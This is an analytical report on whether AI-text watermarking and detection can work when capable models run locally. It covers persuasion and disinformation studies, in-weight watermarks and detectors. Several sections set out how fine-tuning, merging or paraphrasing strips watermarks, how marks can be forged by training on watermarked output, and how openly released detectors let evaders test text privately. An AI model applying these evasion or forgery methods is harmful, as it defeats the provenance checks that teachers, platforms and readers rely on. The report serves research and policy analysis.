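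The comparison did not examine home-sized models separately, but Epoch AI warned that small open models are especially likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. If private tests nearly doubled the lag for home-sized models too, Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months would become roughly one to two years. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, but he rejects the idea that this explains their success. He finds their models less robust in use, particularly with long documents, but not fundamentally different.

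Small models also do worse on factual questions. Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 (medium) overall but scored −42 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, while GPT-5 scored −10. The test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing when the model declines to answer, so Qwen gave 42 more wrong answers than right ones per hundred questions. It made up the difference with a clear lead over GPT-5 on tasks that require using tools and working through many steps.

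Artificial Analysis links the weakness to model size and says that longer reasoning can't make up for it. Qwen3.5's 397-billion-parameter version scored higher, at −30. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* shows that the August model answered only 17% of the questions correctly on a revised version of the test. When it didn't have the right answer, it avoided making one up 71% of the time. A student who asks such a model to write a history essay from memory risks errors and thin content. The risk is much smaller if the student pastes in the course reading, or if the model only rewords an essay that a hosted model wrote.

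The gap also depends on how hard the test is. Qwen3.8 27B scores 90.5% on GPQA-Diamond, so no model can beat it by more than 9.5 points there. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, it scores 79.8% on version 2.1 but only 5.6% on version 4.1, because the newer tasks are far harder. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and its nine tests include physics problems and changes to large software projects. None of them involves writing a term paper or a product review, so a model could be far behind on this index and only slightly behind in everyday prose.

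Artificial Analysis also ranks models by the style of their answers. Among all the models it has ranked, Qwen3.8 27B is at the 19th percentile for rich, varied and well-crafted language and the 85th for filler and generic phrasing. So its prose seems weaker than that of most models, including some it beats at reasoning. That could put off a user who cares about style, but it matters less for a fake review.

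Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index can't be compared. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B scored 49 in 2025 and about 24 in April 2026, although its weights had not changed. Between the two scores, Artificial Analysis had dropped several older tests from the index, including MMLU-Pro, as VentureBeat reported. Qwen3.8 27B's score fell from 52 to 20 in the same way between August and the end of the year. Each row below uses scores from a single version, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

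| Date | Home-sized model | Leading hosted model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Qwen3 30B-A3B: 53 | GPT-5: 69 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.5 27B: 42 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4: 57 | Artificial Analysis |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B: 52 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | Willison; Artificial Analysis |

The home model was behind every time, but people kept comparing it with newer hosted models. Enthusiasts once hoped to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, then GPT-4o, and then GPT-5. Someone who always wants the best model will find the home version disappointing. But the argument that watermarking and detection are futile requires only that local models write well enough, and that standard does not rise every time a company releases a new model.

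GPT-4o was OpenAI's flagship when the company's unreleased watermark became news in August 2024. By March 2025, Google's Gemma 3 27B, which fits on a single gaming graphics card, had a higher LM Arena rating than the original GPT-4o (1,363 to 1,343). People were already handing in essays written by ChatGPT in 2024, and a home computer can now run considerably better models than Gemma 3. The lag of about a year is therefore weak evidence against the first premise, though experiments on persuasion and deceptive writing test it more directly than these benchmarks do.

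## Are local models good enough for the writing that detection is meant to catch?

A local model can be worse than the best hosted one and still write a fake review that shoppers believe. The futility argument requires only that local models write well enough for the task, and that standard depends on the use. A fake review takes a few fluent sentences and hardly any knowledge. A history essay needs facts accurate enough to satisfy the person marking it, and a fraudulent email has to be in the victim's language and include some details about the victim.

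### Persuasion in conversation

The largest experiment on AI persuasion supports different answers on whether local models match the leading models and whether they are good enough. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in a study of 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue, typically for about nine minutes, with a model that was trying to persuade them of a set position. The researchers then compared their agreement with that position, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of a control group who had no such conversation.

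The smallest model they tried to make more persuasive was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which a mid-range laptop can run. They used two methods. One was to fine-tune it on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The other left its weights alone: the model drafted 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, picked the one to send. Hackenburg and colleagues reported these effects:

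| Model | Shift in opinion (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary chat training | 5.93 | 5.1 to 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | 6.72 | 5.9 to 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, replies picked by a second model | 8.97 | 8.1 to 9.9 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | 7.3 to 9.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | 10.1 to 12.8 |

With help, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded people as well as a leading hosted model from the year before. It was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which scored 11.76 in a later round.

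The second model, which picked the replies, was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so the pair that matched GPT-4o could not have run offline. An open-weight model might pick replies just as well, but the researchers did not test one. Fine-tuning the small Llama can be done offline, but it improved the model by only 0.8 points. The average gain across the small Llama and a much larger one was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

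The best estimate for a local model without such help is therefore about 6 points, close to the 6.1 points that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o achieved in another part of the study. That effect is still meaningful, though it is about half of what the best hosted models achieved in conversation.

### Propaganda posts and articles

Most propaganda is one-way. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared messages of 150 to 250 words from 24 models and a set of human writers in an experiment with 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 2 13B, both small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the human writers.

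The overall trend was steeper than those comparisons suggest. On the curve the researchers had planned to fit, a model ten times larger gains 2.9 points, half the average effect. But a curve that levels off sooner fitted the data better, and it predicts a gain of less than one point from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion.

The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) offers a possible reason why size would stop mattering. The researchers graded every message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the side requested. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody. The effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3, and the leading models already had full marks. Size explained much less once the analysis took this score into account. The researchers had not planned this test in advance, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that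 a bigger model adds little once its messages are competent. Competence also took little training. The researchers noted that training on 10,000 publicly available examples was enough to match the persuasiveness of a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had tuned extensively.

Propaganda may also have to pass as human writing. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested whether text from 13 models does, running 4-bit versions of several in a program for local use, much as a home user would. Their 2,340 British readers saw false election stories in four forms: the opening of a news article, the profile of an invented social media user, a post and a reply. Each reader labelled items as human or AI, half of them written by one model and half by people.

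The best model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, passed as human 62% of the time, slightly more often than Google's hosted Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. But it is too big for a 24 GB gaming card, even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Mistral and Gemma, with 7 billion parameters each, and Microsoft's Phi-2, with about 2 billion, are better evidence of what home computers can do. Williams and colleagues found these three smaller models comparable to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, though Gemma sometimes refused the request, which readers can spot immediately.

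The models did worst with a false story about a changed voting date in London, where machine text passed as human 44% of the time on average, compared with 53% and 48% in the two experiments about a member of parliament. Small models' weakness on facts may explain this, since local stories require local knowledge, although the hosted Gemini also did worst there. The "articles" were only two sentences long, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a small model can sustain a full-length report.

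Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate news fragments on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. Each of six models averaged between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is the midpoint, and the models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did not differ significantly from GPT-4o. The study's main finding, that people cannot tell machine text from human text, has weaker support because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. Unless readers saw the human fragments unusually often, only about 50 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing.

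All the small models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones write better. Readers may have improved too. In the study by Loth and colleagues, people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately. Accuracy also rose over the first 15 to 20 items, before tiredness set in. As people get used to AI prose, it could therefore have to be better to pass as human.

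Local models can produce text in sufficient volume. Williams and colleagues cite a Chinese content service that charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, or about $4,500 a month for ten a day. Couch's laptop could write ten articles of that length in under four minutes.

Factual errors don't seem to hurt propaganda much either, though they can lower a student's marks. When Hackenburg's team told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more or less persuasive.

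### Fake reviews and comments

Reviews and comments are even shorter. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) describes a test with 50 product reviews, some real and some written by OpenAI's hosted model o1, in which neither people nor leading language models could tell them apart. The test shows how little readers have to go on in a short review, but o1 is not a small model, so the test doesn't show that a home model would do equally well. The election experiment is more direct evidence, because 11 of its 13 models came closest to passing as human when writing social media posts or replies.

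Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested three open-weight models of 24 to 30 billion parameters and the small Gemini model in Google's Chrome browser. The models replied to 180 Reddit discussions in the voices of eight invented political characters, producing 11,520 replies on consumer hardware with no refusals. The replies scored a median of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 for staying in character, and the scores depended more on the character than on the model.

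However, the judge was Qwen3 30B, which had also written a quarter of the replies, and no person read them. The scores show that models run at home consistently follow instructions about tone and opinion, but they don't measure whether people would believe the replies. The models often missed the requested length of 300 characters. Depending on the model and the setting, between 3% and 59% of replies came within 20% of it.

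It is harder to produce a thousand reviews that don't sound alike. Williams and colleagues found that readers recognised a model's work more easily when its items resembled each other, and Qwen3.8 27B, as the previous section noted, is unusually prone to generic phrasing. Hosted models also have this problem, and GPT-4 did no better than the small models in the same test. A shopper who reads three reviews probably won't notice the similarity, but a platform that can compare thousands might.

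### School essays

A student needs only one essay, but it must be longer, argue coherently and get its facts right, all in the school's language. There is less evidence that small models are good enough for this than for any other use.

*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared essays by open-weight models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with essays by GPT-4 and by people. The automatic graders that came closest to human marks tended to rate GPT-4, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 highest. Both open families include versions too large for a home computer, so the result may not apply to models that run locally. The graders were themselves language models, and they tended to give machine-written essays higher marks than essays by people.

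The same bias affects a result from Estonia. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), OpenAI's hosted GPT-4.1 wrote 20 school-leaving essays in Estonian, and 19 got the full 27 marks. GPT-4.1 was also the grader, and it gave real students an average of 18.2, while human examiners gave them 13.95. Even if the machine essays deserved several points less, they would still have scored above the average student's.

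A student who only wants to pass does not need 27 points, so a weaker model could be enough. How much lower a home model would score in Estonian is unknown, because the persuasion and election experiments above were all in English, the language small models have the most text to learn from. In English, current home models can very likely write a passing school essay if the topic is familiar or the course reading is pasted in. A student has more reason to use a hosted model for a specialised university paper or an essay in a language with few speakers.

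### Fraudulent messages

Fraudulent emails need to be fluent in the recipient's language, but beyond that they mostly need information about the target. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated real phishing emails and another rated 35 that AI had written from people's public social media posts. Participants rated the AI emails as more realistic and less suspicious. Emails that were more personal or had more credible senders tended to be rated less suspicious (correlations of −0.49 and −0.44). Seven of the ten most suspicious AI emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

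Those personal details come from the target's own posts, whichever model is used, though a more capable model may use them more skilfully. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested eight open-weight models offline, including ones with 7, 14 and 27 billion parameters, and found that they often produced usable fraudulent text. The test did not show the text to readers, so it is stronger evidence that small models will write such messages than that they write them well.

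### What better hosted models still offer

If hosted models keep improving, they may keep drawing misusers back to services that can mark and monitor the text, but only where the extra capability helps with the misusers' task.

More capable models are more persuasive in long exchanges. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong link between a model's general capability and its success at changing people's opinions over several turns. Weaker models often hardened participants' original views instead. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) likewise found that larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o persuaded better than smaller ones, whether they had one round of persuasion or three. In the British experiment, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.8 points among models that had all received the same chat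 training.

Size is not the only factor even there. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found widely varying results. Neither the choice of model nor any other single factor explained the variation, but seven studies are too few to rule any of them out.

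Someone who runs a persuasive chatbot, or a fraud that unfolds over weeks of messages, therefore has a reason to prefer a hosted model. But the advantage may be smaller in practice than in the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-filled political discussion with an AI unless they were paid, as the study's participants were.

Text quality mostly no longer limits fake reviews, comments and short propaganda posts. Small models from 2023 and 2024 already wrote them about as well as the hosted models of their day, and a hosted model that is better at physics or programming will not make a two-line comment much more believable. These operations are more likely to be limited by the supply of accounts that platforms do not delete and by the size of their audience, and a better hosted model increases neither.

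## Can a lasting watermark be built into the weights?

Local models can already write convincing reviews, comments and short propaganda posts, so it matters whether their text could carry a watermark too. A user who runs a model locally can replace the sampler, but every sampler starts from the probabilities that the weights produce. If a developer changes the weights so that these probabilities favour certain tokens, in a pattern set by a secret key, ordinary software will produce watermarked text. Researchers have found several ways to do this, and the best of these watermarks are about as easy to detect as the ones companies add on their servers. Making a watermark that survives users' later changes to the model is much harder.

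### Learning the mark from a teacher

One method is to train a model to imitate a watermarked one. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 7B as both the teacher, which ran with a watermarking sampler, and the student, which did not. They first trained the student on ordinary web text, adjusting its weights so that its probabilities for each next token matched the teacher's watermarked ones. In a separate experiment, they trained the student in the usual way on 640,000 watermarked passages generated by the teacher.

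Matching probabilities worked well when the teacher used a green list that depended on one preceding token. For a typical 200-token passage by the student, the chance of an unmarked text scoring as high was about one in 140 million. When the list depended on two preceding tokens, the chance was one in ten, which is useless as evidence. Training for five times as long lowered it only to about one in 80, probably because the student had too much to memorise. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000 possible lists with one preceding token and about a billion with two.

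Aaronson's scheme showed the same pattern. The student learned it well when the random numbers depended on the two preceding tokens, but when they depended on four, the student's text was barely distinguishable from unmarked text. Using only two tokens makes the teacher's writing repetitive, so the versions that harm the writing least are also the hardest for a student to learn.

A model can learn a watermark from marked text alone, so outsiders can forge a company's mark by training on its model's output. Gu and colleagues trained a less cautious model on watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat, which refused every harmful question in their test. The trained model answered 71% of those questions, and its harmful answers typically carried Llama's watermark. The researchers concluded that a watermark can show that a machine wrote a text but should not be used to blame a particular company. *Towards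 Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* points out that forgery matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone who wants harmful text with the model's watermark can get the model to write it.

### Adding noise to the weights

Christ and colleagues mark a model without training it, by adding a small random number to each token's bias in the last layer. A bias is a fixed amount added to a token's score regardless of the preceding text, so the marked model uses some tokens slightly more often than before and others slightly less. The random numbers serve as the watermark's key. To test a text, the developer adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in it. The total should be near zero for unmarked text and clearly positive for marked text. When the random numbers were large enough, this test detected at least 80% of marked answers of about 300 tokens.

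Christ and colleagues also proved that the mark is "unremovable" under certain assumptions. Someone who has only the marked model doesn't know which way the developer moved each of tens of thousands of biases, and random changes are very unlikely to move them all back. Changes large enough to cancel the mark would also ruin the text. In one test, extra noise lowered detection to 50% only once the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text.

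The proof covers only people who change nothing but the biases and who know little about good writing beyond what they can learn from the marked model. Christ and colleagues explain that they need some limit on knowledge, because a person who knew enough could ignore the marked model and train another. According to *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, no prominent open model has biases in its last layer, so a developer would have to add them as a separate component. The paper therefore does not count the mark as durable on current designs.

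GaussMark, which the computer scientist Adam Block and two colleagues published in 2025, adds random noise to a model's existing weights. For each altered weight, the detector calculates whether increasing the weight slightly would make the text more or less probable under the original model. It then measures how closely these results match the noise. In unmarked text, any match is due to chance and follows a bell curve, so a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations wrongly flags 1% of such text, whoever wrote it.

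With GaussMark, noise strong enough to detect easily can also damage the writing. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts with weak noise and strengthens the mark through training. The training rewards the model for writing passages that score highly on the GaussMark test. It also penalizes the model for predicting human text poorly, which keeps its prose from deteriorating.

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked text, MarkTune raised detection of 200-token news passages by Qwen3-4B from GaussMark's 79% to 96%. Google's SynthID-Text, which the sampler applies, reached 99% on the same model. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts a text and is usually lower for fluent prose, rose only slightly, from 4.92 without a watermark to 5.04 with MarkTune and 5.16 with GaussMark.

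MarkTune also withstood paraphrasing better than SynthID-Text. After a paraphrasing program lightly reworded the passages, the detector found 85% of MarkTune's and 58% of SynthID-Text's. After heavy rewording, the figures were 25% and 7%. When the researchers deleted a fifth of the tokens at random, SynthID-Text did much better than MarkTune, with 89% of its passages detected compared with 48%. But few evaders would do that, since it badly damages the text.

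### How OpenStamp works

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, build a version of the green list into the model's last layer. By the time the model reaches that layer, it has condensed the text so far into a few thousand numbers called the hidden state, h. The last layer is a large table of weights, U, and multiplying the two gives a score for every token, Uh. OpenStamp adds another table of the same size, ΔW, so that the scores become

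(U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh

The extra term, ΔWh, is the watermark. It changes with the hidden state, so it makes different tokens more likely in different contexts. The developer adds the two tables before publishing the model, so users receive a single table with no separate watermarking component.

The added table combines three operations.

1. The first rearranges the hidden state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. Bakshi and colleagues trained this step on 1.5 million examples, using another model's judgements of which texts are similar.
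2. The second uses the passage's position in that arrangement to select from 254 green lists. The selection is approximate and often blends several lists.
3. The third raises the scores of the tokens on the selected lists. Each list contains about a quarter of the vocabulary, and a secret key determines which tokens are on it.

Since the choice of list depends on meaning, a paraphrase tends to call up the same lists as the original wording.

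To test a text of T tokens, the developer runs it through the marked and the original model and compares the probabilities that they give to each token that appears in it:

score = (1/T) × Σ ln(p_marked / p_original)

Suppose the original model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "damp" 0.1. If only "grey" is on the green list and the model's score for it rises by 1, the marked model's probabilities are about 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07. A text that uses "grey" here adds ln(0.54/0.3), or about 0.58, to its detection score, while a text that uses either of the other words loses about 0.42. The marked model chooses "grey" 54% of the time, so its text gains about 0.12 on average, whereas text from the original model loses about 0.12. Averaged over 200 tokens, such differences separate marked text from unmarked text well, and the developer does not need to know the prompt.

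Human writing does not come from either model, and its typical score varies with the kind of text. The developer therefore has to set the threshold by testing the detector on samples, and an unfamiliar kind of writing could produce more false alarms than expected, a problem GaussMark doesn't have.

Bakshi and colleagues tested 200-token passages from Llama 2 7B, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human passages. OpenStamp's detector found at least 99.9% of the watermarked passages. At similar text quality, the scheme by Christ and colleagues reached about 87%, while GaussMark and a green list learned from a teacher model reached 45% to 55%. The comparison did not include MarkTune.

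OpenStamp also reached 100% detection on four other models, but its effect on quality varied. Perplexity rose from 13.1 to 15.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 20.3 to 29.9 for the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B. Python code was harder to mark, as it is with hosted watermarks. At a stricter threshold of 0.1% false alarms, the detector found 92% of Llama 2's code samples and 84% of Mistral 7B's.

The paraphrasing results bear on the claim that even a small local model can remove a hosted watermark. Bakshi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B, which fits on a gaming graphics card at 4 bits, reword the watermarked passages while keeping their exact meaning. The detector still found the watermark in 91% of the Llama 2 passages and 79% of the Mistral passages. A company could use such a watermark on its own servers, where it might survive rewording better than today's hosted watermarks do. But Qwen reworded each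 passage only once, and someone less concerned about the meaning could change more. The company would also have to run every text it checked through a language model, which takes far more computation than counting green tokens.

OpenStamp can't protect a model whose original weights are already public, which rules out most models people use today. Anyone with both the original and the marked last layer could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark, so the developer must keep the original private. Bakshi and colleagues accept this limitation. They released marked versions of four popular open models, but these are useful mainly as demonstrations because anyone can download the unmarked originals.

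### What ordinary changes do to the mark

Many people modify open models or download versions that others have modified. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* cites as evidence almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads. The paper argues that a watermark for open models must be durable, meaning that it survives such modifications. It must also meet the usual requirements, which are to keep the prose good, resist edits and forgery, and be hard to notice without the key.

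The researchers marked Llama 2 7B in several ways, modified it and tried to detect the mark in 200-token news passages. They set the detection threshold to give 5% false alarms, so a completely erased mark would still appear to be detected about 5% of the time. The fine-tuning columns show results after 2,500 training steps that updated all the weights.

| Watermark | Unmodified | 4-bit quantization | Equal merge with unmarked model | Fine-tuned on web text | Fine-tuned on maths |
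|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list learned from a teacher | 99% | 98–99% | 50% | 22% | 55% |
| Random biases (Christ and colleagues) | 98% | 98–99% | 93% | 23% | 51% |
| GaussMark | 99% | 95–97% | 68% | 29% | 66% |

Quantization hardly affects the watermark because it is designed to reduce memory use while preserving the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. OpenStamp's detection rate stayed at 100% at both 8 and 4 bits. Someone who downloads a marked model, compresses it to 4 bits to fit a home computer and makes no other changes will therefore still produce marked text. The researchers did not test stronger compression because it damaged the writing too much.

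Fine-tuning does far more damage. A watermark of this kind shifts the model's word choices slightly away from those people normally make, and training on human text pulls them back. The watermark weakens most in the kind of writing used for the training. Even the maths column understates this loss, because the researchers looked for the watermark in news passages, and detection was lower in mathematical text.

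Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found a similar loss in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They taught it a green-list watermark and then fine-tuned it on German or mathematical text, as someone might to make it better at either. At a 1% false-alarm rate, German training cut detection in German from 99% to 14%, and maths training cut detection in maths from 96% to 21%. Outside the subject of the training, detection fell to between 25% and 41%.

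OpenStamp held up better, but only in some kinds of text. Bakshi and colleagues trained watermarked models on instructions and answers, a common way to turn a plain text predictor into a chatbot. After this training, the detector still found virtually all the watermarked news passages. In answers to users' requests, it found 70% of Llama 2's text and 45% of Mistral's. The training did not change the last layer, where the watermark sits. Presumably the earlier layers now passed different hidden states to it, or the model had less choice of words in its answers.

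A developer could avoid some of this loss by adding the watermark after its own chat training. Gu and colleagues suggest this approach because users are less likely to train finished chat models further. It would cover people who run the developer's version, but not those who choose one of the many modified versions.

More training on marked text also helps the watermark survive later fine-tuning. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* tested this in a small experiment with a GPT-2 model, increasing the training from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. After fine-tuning on maths, the detection rate at 1% false alarms was 48% with the shorter training and 81% with the longer. It reached 91% when the model had learned from watermarked probabilities from the start. But fine-tuning on general web text reduced detection to about 60% even with the longer training, and the paper warns that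 the approach would be expensive for a large model.

### Training a mark to survive merging

Merging averages the weights of two or more models, often to combine their skills. It is popular because it needs no further training. Scharff and colleagues report more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. If only one of the models carries a watermark, averaging dilutes it. Even when all the models began as the same watermarked model, separate fine-tuning may have weakened the watermark in each.

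Scharff and colleagues prepared the model for this while teaching it the watermark. Each training step has three parts.

1. The software makes a temporary blend of the model in training and the original unmarked model, in random proportions. The model in training contributes between 10% and 100%.
2. It measures how far the blend's probabilities are from those of a watermarked teacher.
3. It adjusts the model in training to reduce that difference and discards the blend.

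Over 5,000 training steps, the model learns weights that still produce watermarked text when merging dilutes them with other weights. Before merging, its watermark was no easier to detect than one taught in the usual way. After merging, detection was 25 percentage points higher on average than with the usual method, and as much as 51 points higher.

One test merged the German and maths versions in equal parts. Detection in German text was 70% with the new method, compared with 22% with ordinary watermark training. In maths, it was 53%, compared with 8%. The merged model was easier to detect than either version alone, probably because both retained parts of the same mark while the damage from their separate training partly cancelled out.

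The method did little for a model that had been fine-tuned but not merged. Detection in the subject of the training was still only 17% for German and 24% for maths. The researchers think the same approach could protect against other changes, which suggests simulating fine-tuning during the training. Christ and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a sufficiently strong adversary can remove any watermark from a language model.

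The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the futility argument's second premise. Developers can put a mark in the weights that most home users would keep without noticing, because they only compress the model and run it. No published mark reliably survives the fine-tuning that hobbyists and companies do for reasons unrelated to the mark. These marks also need some length of text to be detected. Most tests used 200-token passages, so they are weak evidence of how well detection works on two-line reviews and comments.

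### Weights that are already public

A better algorithm would not watermark the models people have already downloaded. Developers can remove a model from their website, but they can't delete the copies on other people's computers, and anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere. The models already public without a watermark include Llama 3.1 8B (the small model from the British persuasion experiment) and Qwen2.5-14B (the paraphraser in the OpenStamp tests).

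If every developer started watermarking its new models tomorrow, the older, unmarked models would gradually fall behind. People might then switch to watermarked models for specialised essays or long persuasive conversations, but the older ones would still be good enough for fake reviews, short posts and paraphrasing.

### Why developers would mark their models

The marked models in all these experiments are copies that researchers made, so they are no evidence that any major developer has adopted the idea. Adding a mark takes too little computing for that to be the main obstacle. Scharff and colleagues' training took about six hours on eight professional graphics cards, which is trivial next to the computing needed to build a model. However, the marked model lost some ability. The marked Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.9% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 85.0% for the original, and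 a developer that competes on benchmark scores would notice a drop of about three points.

A developer that used OpenStamp would also have to keep the original weights secret and run a checking service for as long as people used the model. The detector needs those weights, so only the developer could offer the service. Most of the people whose text was checked would not be the developer's customers, so it would earn nothing from them.

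Users have little reason to want the mark either. Simon Willison's point about competitive disadvantage applies even more strongly to open models, because users can switch to an unmarked rival just by downloading it. A business that builds a product on an open model may not want its text to carry another company's watermark. Developers would gain a way to recognise their own models' output and keep it out of future training data, but they alone would bear the disadvantages, while much of the benefit would go to teachers, platforms and readers. Few developers are likely to add a watermark without legal pressure.

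If many developers built watermarks into their weights, each would have its own key, so a teacher who wanted to rule out local models would need to check an essay with every developer's detector. If 20 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human essays, and their errors were independent, at least one detector would flag about 18% of human essays. Keeping the overall rate at 1% would require each detector to wrongly flag only about one human essay in 2,000, and with that stricter threshold it would miss more watermarked text that users had reworded or generated with fine-tuned models.

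## Can text from a local model be recognised without a watermark?

Hardly any downloadable model carries a watermark, and fine-tuning weakens the watermarks that researchers have built. A teacher who suspects that a student used a local model therefore usually has only the essay to go on. A post-hoc detector needs only the text. Whether it recognises the text as machine-written depends on how closely the text resembles the machine writing it was designed to detect, not on where the model ran.

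### Trained classifiers and probability tests

Developers build a trained classifier by collecting human and machine texts on similar subjects and training a program to tell them apart. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) describe their company's detector, Pangram, as a language model fine-tuned for this task. It learns the differences from the examples, not from a built-in list of telltale phrases. GPTZero, its best-known rival, also measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies across a text, according to Epoch AI.

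A probability test needs no examples of machine text. It uses an open-weight model to measure how predictable the wording is, since language models tend to choose likelier words than people do. The test can fail when the subject is unusual, because the wording is then hard to predict whoever wrote it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector given only the answer scores the pairing of "capybara" and "astrophysicist" as improbable and labels the text human-written.

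Their test, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second model. If the first model gives a token the probability p, the token's surprise is −ln p. The score is

B = (total surprise of the actual tokens) / (total surprise expected from the second model's predictions)

Suppose both models give "overcast" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "damp" 0.1. The surprises are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, and their average, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.90. Dividing each word's surprise by this average gives a score of 0.57 for "overcast" and 1.34 for "grey". Over a whole text, human writing averages about 1, and Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as machine-written. GPT-4's paragraph about the capybara scored 0.73, so it was correctly classified.

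A model that drew its words in exact proportion to these probabilities would also average 1. The test therefore relies on machine text favouring likely words more than these probabilities do. It also flags human text that models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and the test classified three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written.

### How open weights help detector makers

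Anyone building a classifier can download an open-weight model and generate training text with any settings, in as large a quantity as their computers allow. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) describes a collection of 1.9 billion tokens of text generated by various models. The best detector trained on it classified up to 99.6% of tokens correctly in a test covering 21 models.

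Pangram's training set includes text from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both small enough for a laptop, as well as from Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Masrour and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could use Pangram's internal calculations to tell which of six model families wrote a text, although Pangram's training didn't include that information. The classifier identified the correct family up to 91% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Three of the six families were Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, so open-weight models seem to have recognisable styles much as hosted ones do.

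Probability tests depend entirely on open weights, because they need a model's probability for every token in its vocabulary. Hans and colleagues ran their test, Binoculars, with two versions of Falcon-7B, one with chat training and one without. Researchers now also run it with newer pairs based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, as *SPADE* (2026) does.

Openly released detectors can also help people evade detection. Pangram has released two small detectors that run on a MacBook, so someone with a local model could check its text without any company seeing the text or knowing about the check.

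### How accurate commercial detectors have become

The poor reputation of post-hoc detectors dates largely from 2023. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a detector that caught 26% of machine text in a deliberately difficult test and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

The best commercial detectors now do far better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews. They had four hosted models write passages of similar length on the same content, then ran both sets through four detectors. With the threshold at the middle of each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written and GPTZero flagged 0.7%.

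A fourth detector, a free one trained on text from the old GPT-2 model, was useless. Even at its best thresholds, it wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

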